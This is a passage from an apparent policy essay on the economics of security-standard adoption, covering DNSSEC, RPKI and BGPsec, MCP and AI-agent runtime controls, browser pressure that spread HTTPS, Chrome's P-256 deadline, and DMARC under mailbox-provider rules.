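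A standard that succeeds inside organisations does not always spread beyond them. IPsec can encrypt and authenticate any internet traffic, and companies use it widely for virtual private networks, which connect employees to the company's systems. The company hands out the software and the keys, so it avoids the difficult task of establishing trust with strangers. According to Ozment and Schechter, this use did not encourage adoption elsewhere because it had no benefits outside the organisation.

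DNSSEC depends on many more parties. It protects the domain name system, which translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. In 1990 a researcher reported that attackers could plant false translations in the system's servers. DNSSEC lets domain owners sign their records so that others can detect forgeries. The signatures form a chain in which the root of the system authenticates .com's key, .com authenticates example.com's key, and example.com signs its own records. If any link is missing, nobody can use the chain to verify the records below it. The signatures also have no effect until they are checked, generally by the operator of a resolver, the server that looks up names for users.

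Ozment and Schechter expected government requirements for some agencies, bundled technologies and subsidised software to combine to get DNSSEC widely adopted among those who stood to benefit. They doubted only how fast it would happen. Almost twenty years later, *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026), from APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, put validation at 36% in 2025 and secure delegation, meaning domains whose signatures connect to the chain of trust, at 7%. The model may still be right, but Ozment and Schechter understood it well and still misjudged the benefits when they applied it, which is the danger Thaler warned about.

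In *Calling time on DNSSEC?* (APNIC, 2024), Geoff Huston explained the shortfall in DNSSEC adoption. Registries, resolver operators and domain owners bear the costs, while most of any benefit goes to others. The browser or other application usually can't tell whether anyone checked the signatures, so it has to verify the website itself. TLS, the protocol that secures HTTPS connections, already does this, and a site's owner can set it up with little help from third parties. Huston noted that the most heavily used domains of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple were all unsigned. By combining data on users with data on queries, he estimated that DNSSEC validation took place in only about 1% of cases.

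Enforcement can also hurt the party that does it. APNIC's *Network protocols and their use* (2019) describes what happened when a large US network operator first turned on validation. An error in the keys for nasa.gov made the domain fail the check while public interest in NASA was high. The operator's customers could not reach the site, although the operator had made no mistake. It had to turn validation off or keep a list of exceptions by hand.

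In *Where Did DNSSEC Go Wrong?*, a reply to Huston, Lewis (2024) agreed that the economics were against DNSSEC but suggested that its design might also hinder adoption, since free software and financial incentives had not been enough. The two explanations are hard to separate because an awkward design makes DNSSEC more work to deploy, which also worsens the economics. APNIC's 2026 article gives some support to Lewis, since adoption was still growing slowly even though tools had improved greatly. However, turning DNSSEC on still often involves several steps at different companies, and a mistake can take a domain offline.

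Automation may help show whether the effort of setting up DNSSEC is the main obstacle to its adoption. Several national registries now update the necessary records automatically, and the method works. The registry for .com, which has 159.4 million names, or about 42% of the world's total, cannot do so until ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system, approves. If ICANN approves and .com owners still don't sign their domains, the main obstacle was something other than setup effort.

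### Route-origin validation and path signing

The second pair makes a fairer comparison because both standards protect the same system. The internet's more than 77,000 networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to one another which addresses they can reach. By default, a network has no secure way to check these announcements. If one network announces addresses that belong to another, by mistake or on purpose, traffic can go to the wrong place.

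Route-origin validation checks only where a route starts. The holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed statement, a Route Origin Authorization (ROA), that names the network allowed to announce that block. Other networks can then discard announcements that contradict the ROA. The certificate system behind ROAs is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI). Path-signing protocols, first S-BGP and later BGPsec, also require every network along the route to sign the announcement before passing it on, so that an attacker cannot invent a path.

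ROAs are now widely published. They covered a majority of IPv4 routes for the first time on 1 May 2024, according to Madory's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (2024). APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) reports that 60.3% of IPv4 routes had a valid ROA in February 2026. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* puts coverage at 67.4% of all announced address blocks on 29 June, based on a count by the network operator Hurricane Electric.

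Path signing has made no comparable progress. *Study of Post Quantum status of Widely Used Protocols* (2026) attributes BGPsec's limited adoption to its complexity. *Is Crunching Public Data the Right Approach to Detect BGP Hijacks?* (2025) points to the scale and inertia of the existing network, which have held back fundamental changes despite efforts to encourage them. Engineers are also developing ASPA, a lighter path check in which each network publishes a list of its providers. APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) counted 556 networks with such a record at the end of 2025, up from 87 a year earlier. Soon afterwards, about 0.5% of networks had one, but the specification was still unfinished, so that share is weak evidence either way about whether the standard will spread.

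Most of the contrast follows from the model. A network that filters with ROAs drops only routes that contradict one. It still accepts the 37.7% of routes that have no ROA, so, unlike Bob, it does not have to cut off non-adopters. The ROA records who has promised what. With path signing, a network can verify a route only if every network along it has adopted. If a random half of all networks signed, a path through four networks would be fully signed only one time in sixteen.

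The 60% figure is for publishing ROAs, however, and APNIC found that only 26.6% of its measurement points supported filtering. Indonesia raised its ROA coverage from just over 60% to 90.6% within a year, while filtering reached a little over 22%. Publishing a ROA carries little risk and good tools exist for it, but a network that filters can suffer for somebody else's error. Schulmann and Zhao (2025), in *Learning to Identify Conflicts in RPKI*, point out that an incorrect ROA makes genuine announcements look false, so a network that filters strictly will block legitimate traffic and may lose revenue. APNIC suggests monitoring first, then partial blocking, then full blocking.

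Partial filtering also protects less than the share of adopters implies. *Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era* (2026) cites an estimate that even if 60% of networks filtered, an attacker who announced a smaller slice of someone's addresses would still succeed 40% of the time. A network may discard the false route and then hand its traffic to a neighbour that accepted it. An adopter's protection therefore depends on what its neighbours do, so the network effect that hinders path signing still affects route-origin validation.

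### Traffic revenue as an incentive

Gill, Schapira and Goldberg (2011), in *Let the Market Drive Deployment*, accepted that security alone would not persuade networks to sign paths, and proposed to reward those that did with traffic. Internet providers earn money by carrying traffic for customers, and a network often has two equally good routes to the same destination. Under the proposal, networks that had adopted path signing would choose the fully signed route in such ties, so a provider that signed could take business from one that didn't. Providers would install a simplified version for their small customer networks that had no customers of their own, about 85% of all networks.

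A simulation tested the idea on a map of about 36,000 networks. It began with ten early adopters: five large sources of content, including Google and Facebook, and five of the best-connected providers. Every other provider adopted when it expected its customer traffic to rise by more than 5%, a threshold representing the cost of adoption. By the end, 85% of networks had adopted and 65% of all routes were secure.

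In one case in the simulation, two providers could both carry traffic from Sprint, an early adopter, to the same small customer. One of them adopted and won the traffic. A few rounds later the other adopted too, partly to win back what it had lost. Such gains were temporary, since adopting no longer set a provider apart once most of its competitors had done the same. But refusing was worse, because the providers that held out to the end lost 13% of their starting traffic on average.

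The result depends on low costs. When networks needed a 50% gain in traffic to justify adopting, even 200 well-connected early adopters led only 53% of networks to adopt, and almost all of these were small customers upgraded by their providers. About a fifth of providers did not adopt under any of the conditions because they had no competition for their customers' traffic. In one version of the model, some providers gained by switching the protection off again.

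Randy Bush, a network engineer, thought the paper had missed the main obstacle. According to the Internet Governance Project, he objected that the certificate system would leave providers' routing "at the mercy of the Regional Internet Registries", the organisations that allocate addresses. Providers had until then relied on a loose web of trust among themselves, and Bush asked whether they would consider the security worth giving a monopoly that kind of power over their operations. If he was right, traffic revenue alone could not predict adoption, because providers would also be deciding who would govern them.

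Neither side has clearly been proved right. Holders of most of the internet's routes have since published ROAs in the hierarchy Bush worried about, so fear of the registries did not prevent publication. But institutions seem to affect the pace. Kentik, a network-monitoring company, described how China created ROAs for the vast majority of its routes within weeks. A change that sudden looks more like a coordinated decision than thousands of separate judgments about whether ROAs were worthwhile. Path signing has not spread, so the competition for traffic that Gill and her colleagues envisaged has only been simulated.

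### Why the Model Context Protocol spread

Among agent standards, MCP is the best example of one that benefited adopters immediately. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) described how developers had to build a custom connection for every new data source. Connecting ten AI applications to fifty tools this way could take 500 separate connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool needs to add support only once, for a total of 60 implementations. In a keynote summarised by the Agentic AI Foundation, MCP's co-creator David Soria Parra said that MCP succeeded because writing the same integrations over and over was miserable.

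MCP has grown very fast. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reported more than 700 million downloads of MCP's software kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from more than 90 million in the same month a year earlier. Downloads overstate the number of adopters, since OpenAI's agent kit and other popular packages install MCP automatically. But actual use has also grown. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reported that MCP tool calls made through OpenAI in August were 98 times the January level.

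MCP added security features after its launch, much as Thaler and Aboba would have expected. Authorization came four months later, in the March 2025 version, but employers could not control it centrally until June 2026. In *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, McCaffrey (2026) listed stronger authentication among the changes in the July 2026 release. By then, MCP had become the usual way to connect agents to tools. Its success shows that agent developers quickly adopt a standard that saves them work, but it is weak evidence that they will adopt one whose main purpose is to restrict what their agents do.

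### Runtime controls and agent identity

Runtime controls inside a single company resemble SSH. The company runs the agent, is harmed if the agent leaks a confidential pricing plan, and can install a check without outside approval. In the model's terms, b_i(A) can exceed c_i even when the company is the only adopter. Logging has the same advantage, since an investigator can use a company's own records even if its competitors keep none.

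The comparison with SSH is limited, because SSH let administrators do what they had done before, while a runtime control blocks some actions and will sometimes block the wrong ones. A similar problem discourages networks from filtering routes. The view therefore gives more reason to expect companies to install runtime controls than to set them to "deny".

A company can also gain from runtime control without gaining from a standard for it. If all its agents run on one platform, that platform's own hooks are enough. A common format saves work mainly for companies that use several platforms and for security vendors who want one product to cover them all. The platform makers, however, have to add and maintain the hooks. They benefit if customers demand a common format, but the format also makes it easier for those customers to leave. On this view, use of runtime controls should grow faster than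 use of either the Agent Control Standard or Microsoft's Agent Control Specification.

Agent identity that other companies must recognise is more like DNSSEC. An agent maker that issues credentials gains little until banks and shops check them, and a bank that builds the check gains little until most agents carry credentials. If the bank refuses agents without credentials, it turns away customers whose agents come from makers that haven't adopted them. In the worked example, this cut-off cost raised the tipping point from 4% to 45%. Identity within one employer's systems largely avoids that cost, because the employer can give credentials to all its agents and require its applications to check them. But IPsec shows that such internal use may never spread to dealings between strangers.

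Route-origin validation suggests an easier way to start using agent credentials across companies. An agent maker could publish a statement that all its agents carry a particular credential. A bank could then refuse any agent that claimed to come from that maker but lacked the credential, and still deal with all other agents. The maker would gain some protection against impostors as soon as one bank checked for the credential, and the bank would lose few genuine customers as long as the maker's statement was accurate. An impostor could still claim to come from a maker that had published nothing, or from no maker at all.

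## The view that gatekeepers must force adoption, as browsers did with HTTPS

A standard can also spread because somebody makes it hard to go without it, and HTTPS is the usual example. For about two decades, most website owners did not use it. Then, within roughly five years, it came to cover nearly all the pages people open in Chrome, and over the same period browser makers repeatedly added disadvantages for sites that lacked it. Supporters of this view conclude that some protections need a gatekeeper with a forcing function, meaning a penalty, warning or refusal that puts non-adopters at a disadvantage.

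HTTPS encrypts web traffic so that someone who controls the network in between, such as the owner of a rogue Wi-Fi hotspot, cannot read or change the pages. Encryption alone would not protect a visitor who had connected to an impostor, so the site also presents a certificate. The certificate is digitally signed by a certificate authority that the browser trusts, and it confirms that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular domain name. For the simplest certificates, the authority checks only that the applicant controls the domain. A certificate is no evidence that the site is honest, and many phishing sites have one.

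### Two decades as a minority practice

Netscape created HTTPS to make online shopping safe, and for years people thought of it as a tool for credit card payments. According to *History of HTTPS Usage* (2018), Netscape charged $1,495 for a basic web server in 1995 and $5,000 for one that could handle secure card payments. In 2006, HTTPS was still rare outside merchants and banks. Ozment and Schechter noticed that browsers were partly responsible, because they opened the insecure version of a site by default, even when a secure one existed, and left visitors to check whether the connection was protected. Most visitors couldn't do this reliably.

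Website owners also had practical reasons to avoid HTTPS. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) describes what getting a certificate involved before 2015. An administrator had to choose a supplier in a confusing market, generate a key with obscure commands, prove control of the domain, pay, wait (sometimes for days) and then install the certificate, which alone often took more than an hour. The five largest certificate authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a single domain. Owners had to repeat the process every year or so, and they let about 20% of certificates lapse.

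Browsers were penalising site owners who tried HTTPS and made a mistake, such as letting a certificate lapse, because this could trigger a warning and drive visitors away. Sites that had never had a certificate triggered no warning.

Some large sites adopted HTTPS early. Google made it the default for Gmail in January 2010. That October, a programmer released Firesheep, a browser add-on that let anyone take over the Facebook or Twitter accounts of people on the same public Wi-Fi. GitHub switched all its users to HTTPS within weeks, and Facebook and Twitter offered it as an option early in 2011. But in 2015 HTTPS still accounted for 30–45% of the pages people opened in Chrome.

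### How browser makers raised the cost of HTTP

Google began with its search engine, announcing on 6 August 2014 that it would rank HTTPS sites slightly higher (*Timeline of HTTPS adoption*). Google called this a very lightweight signal, and the direct effect may have been tiny. In Google's *Here's to more HTTPS on the web!* (2016), the retailer Wayfair and the news site CNET both reported that switching to HTTPS had made no real difference to their search traffic. Google published their statements to reassure site owners who feared losing visitors, but the statements also suggest that owners should not have expected to gain many.

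In December 2014 the Chrome team announced that it intended to warn people about sites without HTTPS. Before the warnings began, browser makers started to reserve new features for secure pages. From early 2015 Chrome supported HTTP/2, a faster version of the web's basic protocol, only over HTTPS, although the standard also allows it without encryption. Service workers, which let a page work offline, had the same restriction. In April 2016 Chrome also took away an existing feature by blocking insecure pages from asking for a visitor's location.

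From January 2017, Chrome put a "Not secure" label in the address bar of any HTTP page that asked for a password or credit card number. From July 2018, it labelled every HTTP page.

Browsers then began to upgrade connections automatically. When someone follows an insecure link, the browser tries HTTPS first and goes back to HTTP only if that fails. This takes no extra work from the website owner, and it protects visitors who follow old insecure links to sites that support HTTPS. Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *The State of https Adoption on the Web*, measured the effect in a month of data from more than 140 million Firefox users. About 90.4% of page loads already began as HTTPS, and upgrades of all kinds secured another 1.7%. Most of these upgrades followed an instruction from the site itself, and Firefox's own attempts accounted for about 30% of them. The share is small, but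 it came to more than 1.4 billion page loads.

Browser makers also offered optional, stricter protection. Chrome added a setting in 2022 that asked for permission before opening an insecure site, and Firefox had a similar one. Only about two million Firefox users ever turned it on, and about a third of them turned it off again. User demand alone would have taken a long time to make browser makers act.

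The Chrome team therefore tested the setting as a default by switching the permission prompt on for a small percentage of users in version 141. Thompson and colleagues reported that the median user saw fewer than one warning a week and 95% saw fewer than three. In April 2026 Chrome was due to extend the prompt to more than a billion people who had chosen its enhanced protection against dangerous sites. On 21 October Google announced that the prompt was on by default for everyone.

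The prompt makes up for several weaknesses in the labels. DeBlasio and colleagues pointed out that people often overlook a label in the address bar, and that it appears only after the insecure connection has already exposed their data. Many insecure connections also last only a fraction of a second before the site redirects the visitor to HTTPS, so no label appears. An attacker can still use that moment to send the visitor somewhere else.

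### The ratchet

Browser makers increased the pressure only as adoption rose, and they announced each increase in advance.

| Change in Chrome | Announced | In force | HTTPS share of page loads around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label on HTTP pages that ask for passwords or card numbers | September 2016 | January 2017 | Just over half on desktop computers |
| Label on all HTTP pages | February 2018 | July 2018 | 72–95% by 2019 |
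| Permission prompt before public HTTP sites | October 2025 | October 2026 | 95–99% |

The order matters because people would see too many warnings if few sites used HTTPS. Suppose someone opens 500 pages a week and the browser interrupts them with a warning before every insecure one. If 40% of page loads use HTTPS, they will see 300 warnings a week and will soon stop reading them or change browsers. At 98%, they will see ten. Chrome cuts the number further by not repeating the warning for insecure sites the person visits regularly, which helps explain why the median in the experiment was below one. DeBlasio and colleagues made the same point about the labels, which they considered the strongest warning that was practical while HTTP was still common.

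A browser that refuses insecure sites cuts its users off from those sites, much as Bob in Ozment and Schechter's model cuts himself off from people who don't sign their messages when he rejects unsigned ones. A gatekeeper may be far more powerful than Bob, but it can also lose users.

The Chrome team made exceptions where owners could not reasonably comply. The default prompt does not cover private addresses such as those of home routers. No authority can issue an ordinary certificate for the address 192.168.0.1, because millions of devices use it and nobody owns it. Some manufacturers also had a public page that needed to connect to a device in the home, and browsers blocked the connection if the page used HTTPS. Chrome introduced a permission that lets such pages switch to HTTPS without losing the connection.

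Advance notice alone led some site owners to switch before the penalty took effect, and each one who switched made the penalty easier to impose on the rest. Before the October 2026 change, the Chrome team also contacted the companies responsible for the most insecure traffic. Many of them could switch without much trouble but had never given it any attention.

The labels seem to have stopped increasing adoption before the last few percent of traffic moved to HTTPS. Adoption in Chrome levelled off around 2020, even though every HTTP page had carried a label since 2018. Thompson and colleagues took the plateau as evidence that the remaining risk would last indefinitely unless Chrome did something stronger. The prompt has been on for all users for less than two months, so it is too early to tell whether they were right that it would move the remaining sites to HTTPS.

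This view doesn't fully explain adoption. If gatekeepers apply strong penalties only when most traffic already complies, something else must bring adoption that far. The same would presumably be true of AI agents, because anyone able to turn away agents without recognised credentials would be reluctant to do so while most agents had none.

### Other causes in the same years

In June 2013 Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US surveillance of internet traffic. *History of HTTPS Usage*, whose author worked at Google but wrote in a private capacity, credits the disclosures with changing how technical people thought about HTTPS. Before them, the usual advice was to encrypt purchases and logins. Afterwards, many more people thought everything should eventually be encrypted, including news and reference sites. Facebook made HTTPS the default for all users in July 2013, Google encrypted all searches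 in September, and Wikipedia sped up its existing plans. These sites account for much of web browsing, but the disclosures did little to lower the cost of HTTPS for small sites, and two years later most page loads were still insecure.

Other organizations made HTTPS cheaper. In September 2014 Cloudflare began turning on HTTPS for all its customers for free, although this covered only the connection between the visitor and Cloudflare. Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority run by a non-profit, opened to the public in December 2015. It issues free certificates automatically. Software on the website's server requests a certificate, proves that it controls the domain, installs the certificate and renews it. The certificates last only 90 days, partly to encourage owners to automate the process.

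By January 2019 Let's Encrypt had issued 538 million certificates for 223 million domain names. Many of the owners never decided to get one. *How to bring HTTPS to the masses* attributes 68% of Let's Encrypt's first-year growth to hosting companies, and reports that three companies accounted for 47%. Aas and colleagues counted about 200 hosting providers that had built Let's Encrypt into their services. One of them, Unified Layer, hosted nearly 34 million sites with Let's Encrypt certificates. These companies adopted HTTPS on their customers' behalf without threatening anyone, much as Cloudflare did with error reporting.

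It is therefore hard to say how much browser makers achieved. Felt and colleagues attributed growth among the most popular sites to public demand and to the features that browsers had reserved for HTTPS, and growth among the rest to Let's Encrypt and to publishing platforms such as Squarespace. They were well placed to judge, since several of them worked on Chrome or Firefox, but they did not test this explanation statistically. Their data also end in February 2017, a month after the first labels appeared. The share of the top million sites that offered HTTPS had risen from 30% to 40% in the ten months before that, so labels already in force cannot explain most of the increase, though site owners might have been reacting to the warnings they knew were coming.

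The figures for Let's Encrypt support part of this division. In January 2019 it supplied certificates to about 35% of the top million sites that had HTTPS, but only 5% of the top thousand. Its certificates protected 3.6% of the new secure connections made by users of Firefox's test version. Let's Encrypt can therefore take much of the credit for the number of websites with HTTPS, but it contributed very little directly to the rise in HTTPS page loads. That rise came mostly from large sites, which could already afford certificates.

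Aas and colleagues also tracked about 141,000 sites that stayed among the million most popular from 2015 to 2019. They used the data to show which authorities gained customers, but the counts also give a rough test of the labels.

| Date | Sites without HTTPS | Fall since the previous count | Sites using Let's Encrypt |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | 62,142 | – | – |
| January 2016 | 56,280 | 9% | 330 |
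| February 2017 | 48,511 | 14% | 8,199 |
| January 2018 | 30,115 | 38% | 18,326 |
| January 2019 | 20,362 | 32% | 30,229 |

The number of sites without HTTPS fell by 14% in the 13 months to February 2017, when free certificates were available but Chrome had barely begun to label insecure pages. It fell by 38% over the next 11 months, with the first labels in place and more on the way. One would expect this if the labels worked, but Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates, was also becoming easier to use and gained more of these sites in the second period than in the first. Neither cause explains the earliest drop, since almost 6,000 sites had switched by January 2016, when Let's Encrypt served only 330 of them. Let's Encrypt's later totals also overstate its contribution, because about three-quarters of the long-popular sites that used it had previously had a certificate from another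 authority.

Differences between countries are another reason for caution, because pressure from browsers evidently has less effect in some places. Chrome treats an insecure page in much the same way everywhere, yet in February 2017 HTTPS accounted for 63% of page loads on Windows computers in the United States, 36% in Japan and 29% in South Korea. Felt and colleagues could not explain the difference. Kerschbaumer and colleagues found that by early 2025 both Asian countries were above 90% in Firefox, but Myanmar was at 55.2% and Sudan at 51.2%. Site owners in places with lower adoption may have less money or help. Kerschbaumer and colleagues listed most of the causes discussed here but declined to say which combination had made the difference.

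The causes also depended on one another. Ozment and Schechter had warned that anyone who imposes a mandate must either pay for compliance or face resistance from those who lose by it. If Chrome had labelled every HTTP page in 2014, the owner of a small blog would in effect have had to spend $178 a year on a certificate or look untrustworthy. Once certificates were free, avoiding the same label required much less of the owner. Browser makers helped make them free, since a team at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, was one of the two groups that founded Let's Encrypt. This was also cheap for what it achieved, as the organisation behind Let's Encrypt spent about $3 million in 2018.

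Websites can't use a certificate from an authority that browsers don't trust, so before launching, Let's Encrypt arranged for an established authority, IdenTrust, to vouch for it. Its certificates then worked in nearly every browser from the first day. Gatekeepers can also stop a standard just by ignoring it. No major browser supported DANE, a 2012 standard that would have let domain owners vouch for their own keys through DNSSEC. Websites therefore gained nothing by adopting it, and because hardly any did, browser makers had no reason to add support.

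The claim that gatekeepers must force adoption is therefore too strong for the first half of HTTPS's history. Large sites switched in response to attacks, public opinion and useful features, while small sites switched mostly because of free certificates and hosting companies that did the work for them. The claim is more convincing for the second half, because the owners who had not yet switched had no strong reason of their own to do so, and the browsers' labels coincided with a much faster fall in their numbers.

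### Chrome's deadline for P-256 keys

Browser makers can also force changes to a standard that everyone already uses, sometimes at short notice. On 3 December 2026, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys. It gave website operators 102 days, until 15 March 2027, compared with a year for the permission prompt.

A certificate authority's main key, the root, usually signs an intermediate key, which signs the certificates of individual sites. If either the root or the intermediate is a P-256 key, that is enough to trigger the full-page warning until the site's operator replaces the certificate. According to Cyber Security News Report's *Chrome will distrust P-256 CA keys on March 15, 2027* (2026), Google has not attached a warning to sites' own P-256 keys, though it strongly encourages operators to replace them too.

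Google linked the decision to a greater urgency about post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The deadline is only a step toward it, because the replacement certificates can still use older methods. Chrome and most other major browsers plan to support a new type of post-quantum certificate, which Google expects certificate authorities to offer early in 2027.

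The deadline partly fits the ratchet. Google announced it in advance and contacted every authority with affected keys. Many operators will have nothing to do, since Let's Encrypt says its authority keys of this family are already longer, 384-bit keys. Google's own certificate authority has affected keys and now steers customers towards a different chain. Automation also makes a deadline of months more reasonable than it would have been in 2015. A site that renews its certificate every 90 days will do so at least once before 15 March, and if its authority has changed chains by then, the operator may not notice.

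But the ratchet depended on gradual change, and here the gatekeeper has decided that the risk leaves little time for it. The warning will most likely reach operators who still install certificates by hand, or who have lost track of who installed them. They have to act because many of their visitors use Chrome, even though no law requires it and the IETF has not withdrawn P-256.

### The objection to private power

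Many people who welcome the spread of HTTPS may still dislike how it happened. A few companies decided what millions of websites had to do, and website owners neither elected them nor can appeal to a higher authority. Google's position is especially awkward because it also runs the dominant search engine, sells advertising on other people's sites and operates a certificate authority. Its interests matched those of the web's users on HTTPS, but they may not on the next issue.

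Forced adoption also burdens some users more than others. A warning that appears once or twice a month for someone in Denmark, where 98% of Firefox page loads use HTTPS, could appear daily for someone in Sudan. Felt and colleagues observed in 2017 that such differences make it hard to design one browser policy for the whole world. Some old sites also contain valuable material but have no one maintaining them, so no one would respond to a penalty.

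Because of this last point, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, all at Mozilla, oppose blocking HTTP entirely. Doing so would make old content permanently inaccessible and, in their view, unacceptably restrict the flow of information. They suggest that browsers might one day refuse insecure connections only to sites created after a certain date. A browser would then need to know each site's age. It could look up the domain's registration date or carry a list of exempt sites, but nobody has worked out how to compile such a list without monitoring what people visit.

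Defenders of the browser makers can point out that they enforced an open standard any competitor could implement, and let users click through the warnings or turn them off. They published adoption figures, gave notice, and applied the strictest measures only when few people would suffer from them. Once Let's Encrypt existed, site owners could comply for free with some effort. The rule also served the public, because an insecure site puts its visitors at risk and they usually have no way of knowing it. No government has authority over the whole web, though in theory one could have imposed the same rule with more legitimacy.

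Competition also restrains browsers somewhat, because one that blocks too many sites will lose users to one that doesn't. This is probably the main reason browsers tightened their requirements so slowly. Competition protects users better than it protects website owners, who cannot choose which browser their visitors use. Certificate authorities can argue their case formally in the CA/Browser Forum, where they and the makers of browsers and operating systems agree on common rules, but ordinary website owners are not members.

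The defence is persuasive for HTTPS, where the demand was modest and almost anyone could meet it. But it depends on choices the browser makers could have made differently, including how much notice to give. An operator who thinks 102 days is too short can complain to Google, and has no one to appeal to if Google disagrees.

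## The view that forcing produces compliance without protection, as with email authentication

Mailbox providers have also tried to force adoption of a security standard, with weaker results than the browser makers had. Since February 2024, Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to their users to publish a DMARC policy. More than two million domains added one within the year, but most of the new policies contain no request for receivers to act on forged messages. Sceptics conclude that a gatekeeper gets only what it demands. Whether they are right depends on how a policy affects the handling of forged messages and on what the providers actually demanded.

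### A forged message at the receiving server

An email carries two sender addresses. Readers see the one in the "From" line. The sending server gives the other, the return address, at the start of delivery, so that failure notices can be sent back to it. A sender can put anything in either one.

Suppose a forger writes to a customer of a bank that uses the domain bank.example. The forger owns mailer.example and has set up SPF and DKIM for it correctly. The "From" line contains accounts@bank.example, but the return address is at mailer.example. Under the procedure that Herr and Levine set out, the receiving server would handle the message roughly like this:

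1. It looks up which machines may send mail for mailer.example, the domain in the return address. The forger's machine is on the list, so the message passes SPF.
2. It finds a DKIM signature from mailer.example, fetches that domain's public key and confirms that the signature is valid. The message passes DKIM too.
3. It takes bank.example from the "From" line and looks for the bank's DMARC record, at _dmarc.bank.example.
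4. It compares bank.example with the domains that passed SPF and DKIM. Both were mailer.example, so the message fails DMARC.
5. It reads the bank's policy and weighs it with its own filtering rules to decide where the message goes.
6. It stores the result and, if the bank has given an address for reports, includes it in a regular summary to the bank.

The comparison in step 4 is called alignment. Without it, the forgery would look authenticated, because SPF and DKIM established only that it came from mailer.example. Under relaxed alignment, which nearly all domain owners use, the two domains only have to belong to the same organisation, so the bank can sign a message as mail.bank.example and use news.bank.example in the From address. Strict alignment requires the two domains to be identical.

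The bank states its preference in the record as p=none, p=quarantine or p=reject. Under p=quarantine the forgery usually goes to the spam folder, while under p=reject the server can refuse it during delivery. Under p=none the forgery may still land in spam because of its wording or the forger's reputation, but not because of the bank's policy.

Even p=reject stops only forgeries that use the bank's exact domain. A forger could register a similar domain, or put the bank's name in front of an unrelated address, and still pass every check.

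### The promise that p=none leaves out

SPF and DKIM alone leave the receiver with the same problem as Bob in Ozment and Schechter's model. An unsigned message in the bank's name could come from a criminal or from a branch office whose mail server isn't set up to sign messages.

By publishing a policy of p=reject, the bank in effect promises that its genuine mail will pass authentication. The receiver can then refuse mail sent under the bank's domain that fails, without blocking mail from domains that have no such policy.

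When a bank publishes p=none, receivers can learn that a message failed authentication, but not whether the bank's own mail often fails too. Herr and Levine forbid receivers to change how they handle mail because of a p=none policy. For deciding which mail to refuse, the policy is about as useful as no policy, though the bank can still collect reports and receivers can attach a reputation to the mail that passes.

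### Ten years of voluntary uptake

The IETF published specifications for SPF in 2006 and DKIM in 2007, and a group of companies introduced DMARC in 2012. Large senders adopted SPF and DKIM fairly quickly. According to Firstpost's *Google says it's getting the better of spam and phishing mails*, Google reported in 2013 that 89.1% of the mail reaching Gmail came from servers authenticated with SPF and 76.9% carried DKIM signatures. Google counted more than 3.5 million active domains with SPF, but only about 80,000 with DMARC policies that let it reject unauthenticated mail.

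Four years later DMARC was still rare. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) found it on 4.6% of the million most popular domains in 2017. Of the roughly 45,600 policies, 35,363 were p=none, and only 5,614 were p=reject. More than three-quarters of adopters had published the weakest policy, years before any mailbox provider required one. SPF had a similar gap. About half of the domains that received mail published an SPF record, but only 12.3% of all the domains had a record that specified an outright fail for mail from unlisted servers.

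Interviews in *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017) help to explain this. Mail administrators said that domain owners feared they had forgotten one of their own systems and would block their own mail. Receivers were lenient because senders often made mistakes, and it was easier to let users retrieve a message from the spam folder than to get the sender to correct a record.

### The rules for bulk senders

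*New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) announced Google's rules for bulk senders on 3 October 2023, with a supporting statement from Yahoo. The rules took effect in February 2024. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. A sender who reaches that number once keeps the status permanently.

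Bulk senders must set up both SPF and DKIM, and the "From" line must align with at least one of them. They must also publish a DMARC record, let people unsubscribe from marketing mail with one click, and keep spam complaints under 0.3%. Google accepts p=none as the minimum DMARC policy.

Google tightened enforcement gradually. It began with temporary errors on a small portion of non-compliant messages and planned to start rejecting some of them in April 2024, according to HKCERT's *Google now blocks spoofed emails for better phishing protection*. In November 2025, Google stepped up enforcement with both temporary and permanent rejections.

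Microsoft followed on 2 April 2025, when Puneeth (2025), in *Strengthening Email Ecosystem*, announced similar rules for Outlook.com and Microsoft's other consumer mail services. The rules took effect on 5 May, again for domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day. On its page for senders, Microsoft said that it would first send non-compliant mail to the junk folder and later reject it. Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* now explains the rejection notice to senders who receive it, and gives them a bare p=none as the example record.

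The penalties grew harsher over two years, but the minimum DMARC policy required never changed. Browser makers also raised the penalties for an unchanged demand, but a website could meet that demand only by serving its pages over HTTPS, which protected its visitors immediately. A domain owner can meet the demand for a DMARC record by publishing one that protects nobody.

Google also penalises a missing DMARC record less than most other failures. It may refuse a bulk sender's messages or send them to spam if they lack SPF or DKIM, or don't align. The only penalty its table lists for a missing DMARC record is that the sender loses Google's help with delivery problems, although Google also has an error code for temporarily slowing such mail.

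### What owners published

The rules led more domains to publish DMARC records. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reported that 2.5 million domains added authentication or DMARC records in the first 60 days of 2024. Red Sift's *2.3 million organizations embrace DMARC compliance* tracked 72.85 million domains, of which 91.38% had no DMARC record in February 2024. By 18 December, 2.32 million more had one, and the adoption rate had more than doubled since 2023. Both companies sell email security, but both counted a surge.

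Berezin measures DMARC adoption using daily snapshots of domain records from OpenINTEL, a Dutch measurement project, for the million domains on the Tranco list of popular sites. In the snapshot of 18 July 2026, 458,467 domains published a DMARC record, and 46.9% of those, or about 215,000, enforced DMARC.

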